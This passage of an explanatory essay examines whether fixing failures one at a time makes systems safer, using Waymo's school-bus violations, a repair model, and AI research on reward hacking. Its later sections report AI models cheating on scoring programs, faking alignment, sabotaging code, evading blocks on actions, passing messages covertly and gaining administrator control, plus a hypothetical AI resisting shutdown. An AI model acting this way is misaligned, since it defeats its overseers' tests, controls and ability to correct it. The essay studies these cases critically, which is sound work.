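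That argument is about the number of failures, but some failures do much more harm than others. Suppose a record of 1,000 failures contains 990 scrapes, all of types that recur, and ten severe crashes, each of a type that appears once. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type is 1%, but for severe crashes alone the estimate is 100%. Fixing every type in the record would remove nearly all the scrapes and leave the rate of severe crashes about the same. Adams's figures have the same limitation when applied to safety, because they measure how often faults caused problems but not how bad the problems were.

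There may be too few severe failures to make a separate estimate for them. Waymo's serious-injury rate is based on about three crashes in 271 million miles. With three crashes, the Good–Turing estimate can only be zero (if all are of one type), one-third (if two match) or one (if all three differ). Adding near misses would enlarge the sample, which helps if they come from the same faults as severe crashes.

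### When the record stops applying

Both the estimate and the bound assume that future conditions will resemble those in the record. Littlewood points out that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and wrote in 2000 that nobody could use these models to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

To account for changes in how a system is used, Bishop and Bloomfield divide its use into modes, each with its own faults. When the system enters a new mode, T starts from zero for that mode's faults. For a robotaxi company, a new city could be a new mode. Suppose a city has 20 faults of its own. After the fleet's first million miles there, the bound on the failure rate from those faults is one per 136,000 miles, even if the same cars have driven a billion miles elsewhere. After 100 million miles in the city, it is one per 13.6 million. The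 reliability of the telephone exchanges similarly dropped at times after long use, apparently because newly installed exchanges had different settings or callers used them differently.

Seasons have a similar effect. A fleet that has driven only from April to October may have recorded many types that recur and few that appear once, but it has no evidence about snow. A new software version can invalidate the estimate even on streets the cars have driven often, because retraining changes how often each situation causes a failure and may create new types. The types that appeared once under the old version are then weak evidence about the new one.

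A company can limit these errors by keeping separate counts for each city, season and software version. Each count then contains fewer failures, so the company may wait months for a usable estimate, and by then it may have replaced the software.

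## Whether a fix reaches beyond the incident that prompted it

Nobody can reliably sort a company's failures until engineers know which ones a single fix would have prevented. Waymo has spent more than a year trying to stop its cars from driving past stopped school buses. Violations continued after its first fix, which shows how hard it is to tell which failures a fix will prevent.

### Waymo and the school buses

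All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out (CBS News, *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*). Atlanta's public schools reported six cases between May and November 2025 in which a Waymo drove past such a bus (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025). Austin's school district has videos of Waymo violations going back to the first week of classes in August (FOX 7 Austin, *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*).

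In September, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped bus from a side street on the bus's right. NHTSA, the federal regulator, told Waymo that the car had crossed in front of the bus near students who were getting off, turned left around the bus and passed the extended stop arm on the other side. The incident led the agency to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

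Waymo's engineers had also been studying the rise in such incidents and found a cause in October, according to the company's filing for the later recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). On 30 October a company committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. The update reached every affected car between 5 and 17 November.

The Austin school district wanted Waymo to stop driving while children travelled to and from school. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that company representatives refused at a meeting in November, and at first rejected the district's view that the cars endangered students. By late November the district had documented 19 incidents. In one, according to a letter quoted in Government Technology, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. On 24 November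 Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked Waymo in the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped driving during school travel hours and whether it had fixed the software.

Waymo announced a voluntary recall on 5 December. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company said its recent fixes were sufficient and declined the Texas authorities' request to suspend service. By then Austin had a 20th violation on record. The district told CBS News that the citation for it came after Waymo had reported the problem fixed. Waymo formally filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles.

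Also in December, Waymo held a session to collect data on Austin's school buses, apparently to help its cars recognise them better, but the violations continued. The magazine Wired reported four more in Austin, which brought the city's total to at least 24 by mid-January 2026, and Education Week (2026) put Atlanta's total at nine. An Austin school police official told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to offend again after getting a ticket, but that "the Waymos were not learning."

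### A fault that arrived in an update

Waymo told NHTSA that its cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, the company released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users were about to do. With the new predictions, Waymo said, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus. The car would then drive on to clear the path while the stop arm was still out.

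It is sensible on its own for a car to stay stopped for a school bus, and for it to get out of the way of a bus that is trying to move. The older feature did no known harm of this kind until a change elsewhere in the software made it act at the wrong moment. The November update stopped the cars from prioritising clearing the way over staying stopped, and Waymo says it also improved their behaviour around school buses in other ways.

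This was a real cause, and Waymo may well have removed it, but the earliest incidents probably had some other cause. Waymo dated the first known event of this kind to 22 September and linked 12 citations to this cause, all between 25 September and 14 November. The August release reached most of the fleet only in mid-September, whereas Atlanta's count begins in May and Austin's in August.

By late November, Atlanta had six incidents and Austin had 19, a total of 25, about twice the 12 citations Waymo linked to the fault. Police don't issue a citation for every incident, so the difference of 13 isn't a count of other faults, but it also gave Waymo some reason to expect more violations after the repair.

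The December data session also suggests a second problem. A car that recognises a school bus but misjudges whether it is in the way needs a change to its priorities, whereas recordings of school buses would help more if the car sometimes failed to recognise the bus or its signals.

### A wrong answer from a person

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. This account is from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency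 that investigates transport accidents.

Koopman had described the same kind of failure, in which an assistant gets the colour of a traffic light wrong and the car obeys. The November update could hardly have prevented this incident, because the car had stopped and then followed an assistant's instruction. Waymo could instead train its assistants differently, show them a clearer picture, or make a car stay put whenever it can see an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant says.

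The Waymo and five passenger cars driven by people passed the bus while it was stopped, and nobody crashed. Two days later another Waymo passed an Austin bus, this time on a route for students with special needs.

The NTSB has released only preliminary facts and hasn't determined a probable cause. The agency is also investigating a violation in Austin on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

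### Counting incidents before and after the fix

NHTSA reopened the matter on 6 November 2026 with a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency is examining whether the earlier update was adequate and what caused the later incidents, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

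Outsiders can't check the majority that NHTSA found because the filing marks the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The published counts look quite different, with 25 incidents in the two cities by late November 2025 and at least eight more by the end of January. NHTSA must either know of unpublished later incidents or have left out many of the early ones.

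Even if a clear majority of the incidents came after the fix, that would not show that the fix did nothing, because Waymo's fleet was growing and the time since the fix is much longer than the two months when the fault was active. Suppose the cars passed 10 buses in the two months before a fix and 15 in the four months after it, while the miles driven per month rose by half. Then 60% of the incidents came after the fix, but the rate per mile halved.

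Growth on that scale is realistic. Going by its published totals, Waymo's driverless mileage rose from about two million miles a week in October 2025 to nearly four million a week in the spring of 2026. The company listed 3,067 vehicles in the school-bus recall and 3,871 in the construction-zone recall the following summer. Violations per week might have doubled with no change in how the cars behaved.

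Austin's own figures are weak evidence of whether the update reduced incidents in its first weeks. The 19 incidents occurred over about 13 weeks of classes, or about one and a half a week. At least five more followed by mid-January, over about five weeks of classes, excluding holidays. The old rate would have produced about seven. If incidents are independent, there would be about a 30% chance of seeing five or fewer even if the update had changed nothing.

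The later record is better evidence. Before the fix, Waymo's cars received 12 citations for this behaviour in about seven weeks. Schools were open for roughly 20 weeks between the start of April and early November 2026, so at the old rate the cars would have received more than 30. If they received none, luck can't explain the drop.

Other changes might explain part of it. Waymo paused service in Austin and Atlanta in May because of floods, and it may have changed where its cars drive during school hours. Cities also differ in how many violations they catch. Austin has had cameras on all 519 of its school buses since 2024, according to School Transportation News, so a long period without recorded violations there is stronger evidence than one in a city with few cameras. But the statement about citations comes from Waymo, and NHTSA is still asking questions.

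Waymo's cars have probably become much better at stopping for school buses, which supports the case for steady correction. But the March violation in Austin came more than three months after the company had called its fixes sufficient, and children at those bus stops were at risk in the meantime. The restriction the Austin school district requested would have protected them whatever the cause of the violations.

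### Fixing failures one at a time or by the group

The school-bus fix was broader than a point fix because it covered every case in which the system classified the car as blocking a bus. But the district was concerned with a broader class, which included every case of driving past a stopped bus. Chang and colleagues argue that companies should aim at the broader class from the start, and they extend their model of reactive repair to show how much time this could save.

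As before, the system meets one of M situations at random in each round. This time the situations fall into K groups of equal size, each with one underlying cause. After a failure, the developer can try to repair only that situation, which works with probability p_R (the earlier p), or its whole group, which works with probability p_P. Chang and colleagues assume that group repair is harder, so p_P is smaller than p_R.

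The expected number of rounds until nothing is left to fix is

one at a time: (M / p_R) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

by group: (K / p_P) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K)

Both formulas come from the coupon collector's problem, in which someone tries to complete a set of picture cards by buying packets that each contain one random card. The first packets nearly always contain a new card, but when only one card is missing, almost every packet contains a duplicate.

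Repair works the same way. When r situations remain unfixed, the chance that one of them comes up in the next round and is successfully repaired is r × p_R / M, so the average wait for the next success is M / (r × p_R) rounds. Adding up the waits from r = M down to r = 1 gives the first formula. The same derivation, with groups in place of situations, gives the second.

In an example with 1,000 situations in ten groups, a repair to a single situation succeeds half the time, and a repair to a whole group succeeds a quarter of the time. Repairing all the situations takes about 15,000 rounds on average if they are repaired one at a time, and about 117 if they are repaired by group.

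Group repair also keeps the list of known but unfixed problems short. In the model, a developer whose repair fails moves on and tries again only when the problem recurs. That backlog peaks at about 250 situations with single repairs, after roughly 1,400 rounds, and at about 11 with group repairs. Chang and colleagues care about this because people have to track every open problem and check it again after each release.

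### When the advantage disappears

With ten groups of 100, group repair needs fewer rounds than individual repair as long as it succeeds more often than about once in 510 attempts. Group size matters far more than the success rate, as the same formulas show when the success rates are held at 0.5 and 0.25.

| Number of groups | Situations in each | Rounds, repairing by group | Rounds, repairing one at a time |
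|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 117 | 14,971 |
| 100 | 10 | 2,075 | 14,971 |
| 500 | 2 | 13,586 | 14,971 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 29,942 | 14,971 |

With pairs, the gain is only 9%. If every situation has its own cause, group repair takes twice as long, because the developer attempts a harder repair with no extra benefit. Chang and colleagues write that the advantage then shrinks towards the reactive baseline, which slightly understates the drawback, since group repair is slower in this case.

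The model also assumes that every situation is equally likely, all groups are the same size, and no repair undoes an earlier one. The paper acknowledges these simplifications and says they don't affect the comparison.

The saving does depend on another assumption in the model, that a successful group repair fixes all 100 situations in the group. If every group repair missed a tenth of its group, and the developer had to fix the 100 leftovers one by one, finding and fixing them would take more than 10,000 further rounds, and most of the saving would be lost. The failure rate would still have fallen by 90% in about the first hundred rounds, which may be all that the developer needs. Group repair is therefore a fast way to make a system much better, but how much it helps with the last few failures depends on how complete each repair is.

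The model also assumes that each situation belongs to a single group. Waymo's fault doesn't fit that assumption, because it came from a conflict between the rule about stopping for school buses and the rule about not blocking them. Engineers could have tested each rule separately and found nothing wrong.

The hardest step is finding the groups, which has to happen before any of this. Chang and colleagues propose starting from written requirements, such as a driver's handbook or official guidance on automated driving. Engineers, with the help of language models, would break these down into factors such as "yield for public service vehicles" or "driving in low visibility". They would then match each observed failure to the factors behind it and look for weak areas. A failure involving a fire truck parked across several lanes at night would count against both factors, and the repair would cover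 both.

A handbook is attractive because it covers situations the fleet hasn't met yet. But it is still a list that people wrote, and the paper leaves open how to discover all the factors that belong in it. The paper lists this among six open problems and doesn't test the method on a working system. Its proofs show how much grouping would help if the groups were real and engineers could find them.

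### A fire truck, a school bus and some dummies

The paper's main example of an overly narrow patch is weak. In 2023 a car hit a parked fire truck that had its lights on, and the car's driver died. Chang and colleagues write that in 2025 the same driving system had a potentially fatal crash involving a parked school bus. They conclude that the company had patched the first case without addressing the cause the two crashes shared, public service vehicles stopped in traffic with people nearby.

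The article they cite for the 2025 event is titled *Tesla Model Y driving on FSD knocks down kid-sized dummies*, so the event appears to have been a staged test rather than a real crash involving a child. The car in the fire truck article was on Autopilot, according to that article's title. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (FSD) and Autopilot as separate products, and both require a driver to supervise, so it isn't clear that the two events involved "the same" system or an autonomous one.

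There is also no direct evidence of a patch. Chang and colleagues infer one from the lack of later reports of crashes into fire trucks. Such crashes are rare, so a few years without reports might mean that Tesla fixed the problem, that it fixed something broader, or that no Tesla on Autopilot happened to have a fire truck in its path. This doesn't undermine the general argument, which rests on the mathematics. Waymo's record with school buses would have been a better example, because the company said publicly what it had changed and the districts kept filming.

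### How fixes go wrong

The simplest reason a fix fails is that the diagnosis was wrong. When a car passes a school bus, engineers have to work out whether it missed the bus, misread the lights, misjudged its own position or obeyed a bad instruction. These errors can look identical from outside the car. A diagnosis can also be right but incomplete, as Waymo's probably was. The fix then passes every test the engineers base on that diagnosis, but the next violation comes from a cause they weren't testing for.

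A fix can also be too narrow for the cause it addresses. This is a particular danger when engineers retrain a system on recordings of its failures, because the system may learn an incidental feature that the recordings share. Cars trained on the 19 Austin incidents, for example, might stop reliably for buses in Austin but less reliably elsewhere.

The engineers could easily check how far the fix reaches by preparing it with 12 of the 19 recordings and testing it on the other seven. If the new software fails on several of those, the fix doesn't reach far. Passing all seven is weaker evidence than it seems, because a system that still failed in one such situation out of three would pass all seven about 6% of the time. If every recording comes from the same city, the test can't show how the software would perform in another.

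Retraining can weaken unrelated skills in a way that ordinary code changes don't. A neural network stores what it has learned in one large set of numbers, and training on new examples adjusts many of them at once. If the new examples contain only school buses, the network can get worse at something else without being corrected. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Developers usually mix old examples with the new ones and rerun old tests before a release, but this protects only the skills that those examples and tests cover.

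Chang and colleagues leave forgetting out of their calculations, but including it may strengthen their case. In the earlier example, single repairs require 1,000 successful retrainings and group repairs require ten. If one retraining in ten revived an old failure, single repairs would revive about 100 failures and group repairs about one. But each group repair changes more of the system's behaviour, so it might do more damage.

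Fault reinjection is the broader danger because any change can introduce a new fault. Suppose a program has 100 faults and each repair adds a new one with probability q. On average, engineers need 100 / (1 − q) repairs to clear them all. If q is 0.2, they need 125 repairs instead of 100, which is a manageable increase.

Counting faults is misleading, however, when some cause far more failures than others. Suppose a fleet's engineers have fixed all the common problems and now repair a fault that causes one failure per 100 million miles. The repair has a 5% chance of creating a fault that causes one failure per million miles. On average, it removes 0.01 failures per million miles and adds 0.05, so it makes the fleet less safe, even though 95% of such repairs create no new fault.

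That is a reason for caution late in a system's life. But the same 5% risk is well worth taking for a fault that causes a failure every 100,000 miles, since removing it saves 10 failures per million miles. Littlewood's system with a levelling failure rate may have reached the point where fixes add as many failures as they remove. A company can delay that point by testing each change more thoroughly or releasing it to a few cars first, so that it finds a common new fault before the whole fleet has it.

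Waymo's August release shows how large the effect can be. An improvement to the way the cars predicted traffic led to at least 12 citations within two months. Nobody outside the company knows whether the release was a response to an earlier failure. Waymo found the cause about a month after the first known event, and defenders of correction count that speed among the advantages of a monitored fleet.

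### Safety training that worked only in conversation

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, face the same question about how far a fix reaches. They usually correct bad behaviour by training the model further, and they can't tell exactly what it has learned by inspecting it.

Developers can sometimes undo the change that caused a problem. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, so that it flattered and agreed with users too readily. After signs of this emerged in use, the company withdrew the update and added tests for sycophancy to its process. Chang and colleagues give this as an example of reactive repair. Going back to the previous version removes whatever the update introduced, so it doesn't depend on a correct diagnosis. The new tests reach beyond the incident because they can catch the same behaviour in later models.

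Going back is harder if the problem comes from training that the developer wants to keep. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied such a case at the AI company Anthropic. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is marked, without doing the task properly. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from the company's training process, where cheating earned high scores.

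The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage code while working as a programming agent.

The researchers then gave the model standard safety training, using prompts that resemble ordinary chats. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it carried out work over many steps. A developer who had tested it only in chats would have thought the problem was solved.

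Three other remedies worked. The first was to prevent the cheating. The second was to include more varied situations in the safety training, rather than chats alone. In the third, called inoculation prompting, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour did not follow, presumably because cheating with permission gives the model less reason to act badly elsewhere.

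Two of these remedies address the source of the problem, and the third broadens the range of examples from which the model learns to behave. The standard training did neither, and it worked mostly in situations like its examples. We can't infer from the experiment how often this happens in practice, because the researchers deliberately taught the model about cheating. But it does show that a fix can pass all the tests in one setting and leave the fault in place in another, which is a good reason to test a fix in settings its training examples didn't come from.

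## Whether a goal-seeking system finds a way around the fix

Most failures described so far began with an event outside the system, such as a flood, and fixing one didn't make another more likely. But some systems search for the best way to reach a goal. If engineers forbid the option such a system has chosen, it switches to the highest-scoring option still allowed. That option may do the same harm, so the failure can return even when nothing unusual has happened.

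### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, calls this problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". He explains it in an entry of that name on the website Arbital, using the story of an AI whose goal is to make people happy.

At first the AI tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. After its programmers make it more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. They notice in time and subtract 100 points from any plan in which the AI administers heroin, so it plans to use cocaine. They penalise every drug on a list of prohibited drugs, so it considers inventing a new one. They forbid it to force any psychoactive drug on people, so it plans to build a separate machine to do it. When they rule out machines, it plans to pay people to administer heroin. When they rule that out too, it plans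 an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily.

After a penalty for persuasion is added, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage, and all seems well. Then it becomes so capable that nobody can edit it against its will, so it may be too late for another patch when it finds that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

The table shows the mechanism with invented scores. Each penalty subtracts 100 points, and the AI always picks the plan with the highest score.

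| Plan | Original score | Heroin penalised | All drugs given by the AI penalised | Paying others penalised too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give people heroin | 95 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Give people cocaine | 90 | 90 | −10 | −10 |
| Pay others to give people heroin | 85 | 85 | 85 | −15 |
| Tell jokes and take out the garbage | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Plan the AI picks** | Heroin | Cocaine | Paying others | Jokes and garbage |

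Cocaine comes second for the same reason that heroin comes first. Both produce intense pleasure, which is all the score measures.

Unlike in the Jelinski–Moranda model, the early repairs here don't reduce failures, because the AI picks a harmful plan every time until the programmers have blocked all three. If 50 harmful plans scored above the best acceptable one, the first 49 point fixes wouldn't make harmful choices any less frequent. A class fix aimed at what the 50 plans share would work at once, if somebody could write it. An AI that becomes more capable may also think of new harmful plans that score above the best acceptable one, so its good behaviour after the last patch is evidence only about the plans it could think of at the time.

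### Why some problems resist patches

Arbital's *Patch resistance* traces the wider problem to two sources. One is that some behaviour helps with almost any goal. Whatever an AI is trying to do, it can usually do more of it if nobody switches it off. Suppose programmers write a shutdown function and the AI deletes it. They penalise deletion, so the AI writes a program that restarts the AI after each shutdown. They penalise running after a shutdown, so the AI builds another system to continue its work. Each patch blocks one method but leaves the AI with the same reason to avoid being switched off.

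The other source is that what people want can be too complicated to specify by listing what to rule out. An AI that maximises smiling might pin people's lips into smiles, and one that maximises pleasure might drug people or alter their genes. Smiles and pleasure usually accompany a good life, but the plan that produces the most of either doesn't lead to a good life.

Yudkowsky stresses that a problem that resists patching may still be solvable, and he gives an example from the history of AI. A burglar alarm suggests a burglar, unless an earthquake has just happened. Researchers who represented such reasoning in logic needed more and more special cases. Causal models, which record what causes what and with what probability, later handled the same reasoning compactly. A long series of patches may therefore mean that engineers are representing the problem badly. Yudkowsky doubts that human values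 have a simple description, but he thinks researchers should look for safety measures that do.

### Learning the rule behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed using the patches as examples for the system to learn from. He imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its engineers tell it not to break white vases, and next time it breaks a blue one. After similar patches for red and black vases, the robot could infer that it shouldn't break any vases. The individual patches would then prevent the whole class of mistakes without the engineers writing a general rule. The robot has to generalise a little anyway, since the patch for white vases must work in every room and in any light.

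Armstrong hoped that a system could also infer restrictions very unlike its examples, such as not imprisoning small children. He said the example patches must have enough depth for the system to work out most of the others people would want, and the system must not simply learn to manipulate the people who write the patches. He left open whether anyone could meet either condition.

Manipulation is a danger because a learner tends to learn the simplest rule that fits its examples. This helps when a system is corrected for breaking vases of particular colours, since "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours to avoid. But if people reward a system by pressing a button, the simplest rule may be that button presses are good. The system could then seek presses by deceiving or pressuring whoever controls the button.

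Yudkowsky doubts that examples of unwanted plans would cover all the ways a plan can go wrong, so he expects the problem to return whenever the system gains new options. Children, however, seem to learn what to avoid from few examples. A child scolded for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that it's fine to break a blue one.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a similar formal result for a method that corrects a system's reward using people's preferences between pairs of behaviours. Under the paper's assumptions, once a further correction no longer changes what the system does, the system performs at least as well as a reference policy, an existing way of behaving used as a benchmark. This rules out some reward hacking, but the guarantee is weak if the benchmark is poor.

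### What trained systems did after a repair

Many AI systems are trained by reinforcement learning, in which they try many actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. Training is therefore a search for actions that earn reward, and it can strengthen behaviour the designers never wanted. Researchers call such behaviour specification gaming when it satisfies the letter of a task but defeats its purpose.

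In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval war game. It put warships among the fuel ships at the rear so that they could swap places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers changed the rules to slow these swaps. Lenat wrote that the changes created more loopholes than they removed, including one in which a damaged ship sank itself to avoid slowing the fleet.

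*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised researchers. In one, researchers rewarded agents in the computer game StarCraft for damaging enemy units. Some units could regrow their shields, so the agents let them recover and damaged them again instead of destroying them. After the researchers closed this loophole, the agents broke the simulator.

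In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the playground and penalised leaving it. The agents then developed the kind of tactics the researchers wanted, but they also exploited errors in the simulated physics. Seekers surfed on boxes to reach the hiders' shelters, and hiders pushed ramps out through the playground walls.

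Some simple fixes held. An agent playing Pokémon earned reward for screens it hadn't seen before, and it got stuck watching animated flowers and water. Raising the threshold for what counted as new was enough to make it explore the rest of the map.

Training can teach a system to mislead the people who correct it, as it did with a robot claw. People watched video clips and judged which behaviour looked closer to grasping an object. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers corrected that particular behaviour by adding visual cues for depth.

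Dharna and colleagues chose these cases because they were surprising, so we can't tell from the collection how often repairs fail. The new flaws that the search found also weren't always similar to the old ones. For example, surfing on boxes has little in common with running away with a wall.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested repeated patching more systematically. They built 72 simulated systems of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations that authorities had later amended to close loopholes. They removed those amendments and trained a language model to score well under the original rules. Whenever the model exploited a loophole, the software added a patch forbidding the exploit, and any later plan that broke a patch earned no reward. The model found loopholes matching 61% of the removed amendments, though it was not instructed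 to look for any.

Multiplying the penalties in the rules by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. When the researchers continued for 100 rounds in five of the rule systems, the best scores came early, but new loopholes kept appearing until the end. Some later plans complied with the wording of the patches but used the same method as before.

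This is the closest experimental match to Yudkowsky's story. But those later plans often scored low, so the patches may have made loopholes less rewarding without eliminating them. The experiment also created the conditions for the effect by rewarding only plans that no patch forbade. A language model calculated the consequences of each plan, so we can't infer from the results how often a real institution's patches would fail.

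### Cheating in spite of instructions

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes tests of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. On one set of AI research tasks, o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs, for example by altering the program that scored its work. On a broader set of tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087 runs. In the research tasks, o3 could see the whole scoring program, which METR suggests made cheating easier and may have prompted the idea.

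METR then added different instructions to a task in which o3 often cheated, and ran each version 20 times.

| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods that the designer probably intended | 19 of 20 |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 14 of 20 |

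With so few runs, chance could explain all these differences. o3 did recognize that cheating wasn't what people wanted. When METR asked it ten times whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. So even if a system infers the general rule, as Armstrong proposed, it may not act on that rule when training has rewarded something else. The safety training that worked only in chats similarly failed to change behavior in other settings.

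Other wording may work better. In a one-week project published on the blog of BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, o3 cheated in all ten runs of a similar task. Clearer instructions didn't help, but when a line threatened disqualification for cheating, it cheated in only three of ten. If the line had no effect, a difference that large would occur less than once in 500 such experiments. The author considers the fix brittle and doesn't know why it worked.

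Cheating was still common a year later. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. METR was trying to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

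*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. One task had no honest solution because the institute had set it up wrongly. A model tried to reach the institute's own systems from an outside internet service, and security alarms went off.

Yudkowsky's story suggests that growing capability makes patches fail. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks training methods matter a lot. The story could still be right, since a more capable model could cheat just as often but find methods a weaker one would miss.

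Two cases from 2026 show agents getting past a specific block. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the agents tried other commands to get around the block. At OpenAI, models in training exploited an internal software management system for over two months, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. The company discovered this in early July after a crash, revoked the models' access and patched the flaws. Within days, the models found a new way to communicate through the same system.

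Rogero wrote the report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, so it isn't a neutral survey. But the OpenAI case comes from a security conference presentation, and it closely fits the pattern of a patch that blocks one route but leaves the incentive in place.

### Repairing the test instead of the model

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and repair the test it exploits. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, did this for 102 computer tasks, each with a program that checks whether an agent has completed it. They first isolated the checker from the agent's workspace. Then a fairly weak model repeatedly looked for ways to cheat, and each success led to a repair. Finally, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, attacked each task three times.

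| State of the checkers | Tasks exploited, checker hidden | Tasks exploited, checker visible |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.3% | 100% |
| Isolated, no repairs | 47.1% | 99.0% |
| After 2 rounds | 28.4% | 84.3% |
| After 5 rounds | 19.6% | 79.4% |
| After 15 rounds | 17.6% | 71.6% |
| One repair based on up to 15 recorded attacks | 38.2% | 87.3% |

These results are good evidence for correction, even against a system that searches for a way around it. Repairs by a weaker model protected most tasks from a stronger one, and repeated repair worked better than a single repair based on many attacks. The repairs only slightly reduced Opus 5's success rate on honest attempts, from 93.1% to 91.2%. When Zeng and colleagues left out the steps that protected honest solutions, the rate fell to 71.2%.

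The gains soon shrank, though. With the checker hidden, the last ten rounds protected only two more tasks. When Opus 5 could read the checker, it still exploited 73 of the 102 tasks.

A low rate in three attempts may also be a poor guide to training, where a system makes many more attempts. If a system exploits a flaw once in 100 attempts, three attempts would reveal the exploit only about 3% of the time, but a thousand would almost certainly reveal it. Training could then strengthen the exploit. Zeng and colleagues leave testing their method during training to future work.

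*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) reports similar trouble with written marking schemes. After the first repair, an attacking model found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84%), and a second round of repair patched those too. In a larger set of 2,796 tasks from the same run, the honest answer came out ahead on only 33% after repair, though that was up from 0.1% before.

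### Which systems the argument covers

Yudkowsky lists three conditions for the problem. The system must be searching for options that score well, there must be too many options for anyone to check them all, and the designers must be unable to define exactly what they want. In tic-tac-toe, designers who forbid the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none has the same effect. Chess has far too many positions to check, but designers can define winning exactly, so they don't have to keep patching the program's goal.

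A driving system that misreads a scene doesn't meet the first condition. When Waymo's cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs, they weren't looking for closures they could get past. Training them to recognise more signs doesn't make them seek out the ones they still miss. The remaining failures depend on what the cars encounter on the road, so the earlier calculations about rare situations still apply.

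A route planner searches for the fastest route available, so if a company closes one low crossing during rain, the planner picks the next-fastest route, which may use another low crossing on the same creek. The company can prevent this by closing every road at risk of flooding, because its map already lists all the roads. A driving model trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator is closer to the AI in the story, since training could strengthen any manoeuvre that scores well by mistake.

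AI agents with broad access to computers fit the conditions best. They can combine commands in countless ways, and passing a test only approximates what people want from them. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's entry, one commenter agrees that maximising a goal while excluding bad methods is hopeless, but expects sensible developers to avoid that design. Yudkowsky replies that advanced agents will probably maximise something anyway. Today's language models are somewhere in between, because developers don't give them a single formula to maximise but often train them to score highly on imperfect tests.

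Yudkowsky would rather have an AI choose only from approved kinds of plan than from any plan that hasn't been forbidden. Similarly, a robotaxi's operational design domain lists the streets where it may drive. An agent's list might contain approved programs and websites. This would exclude dangerous tools that nobody had thought to forbid, but an agent can still misuse an approved one, as OpenAI's models did when they passed messages through a software management system.

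## Whether the first failure can be afforded

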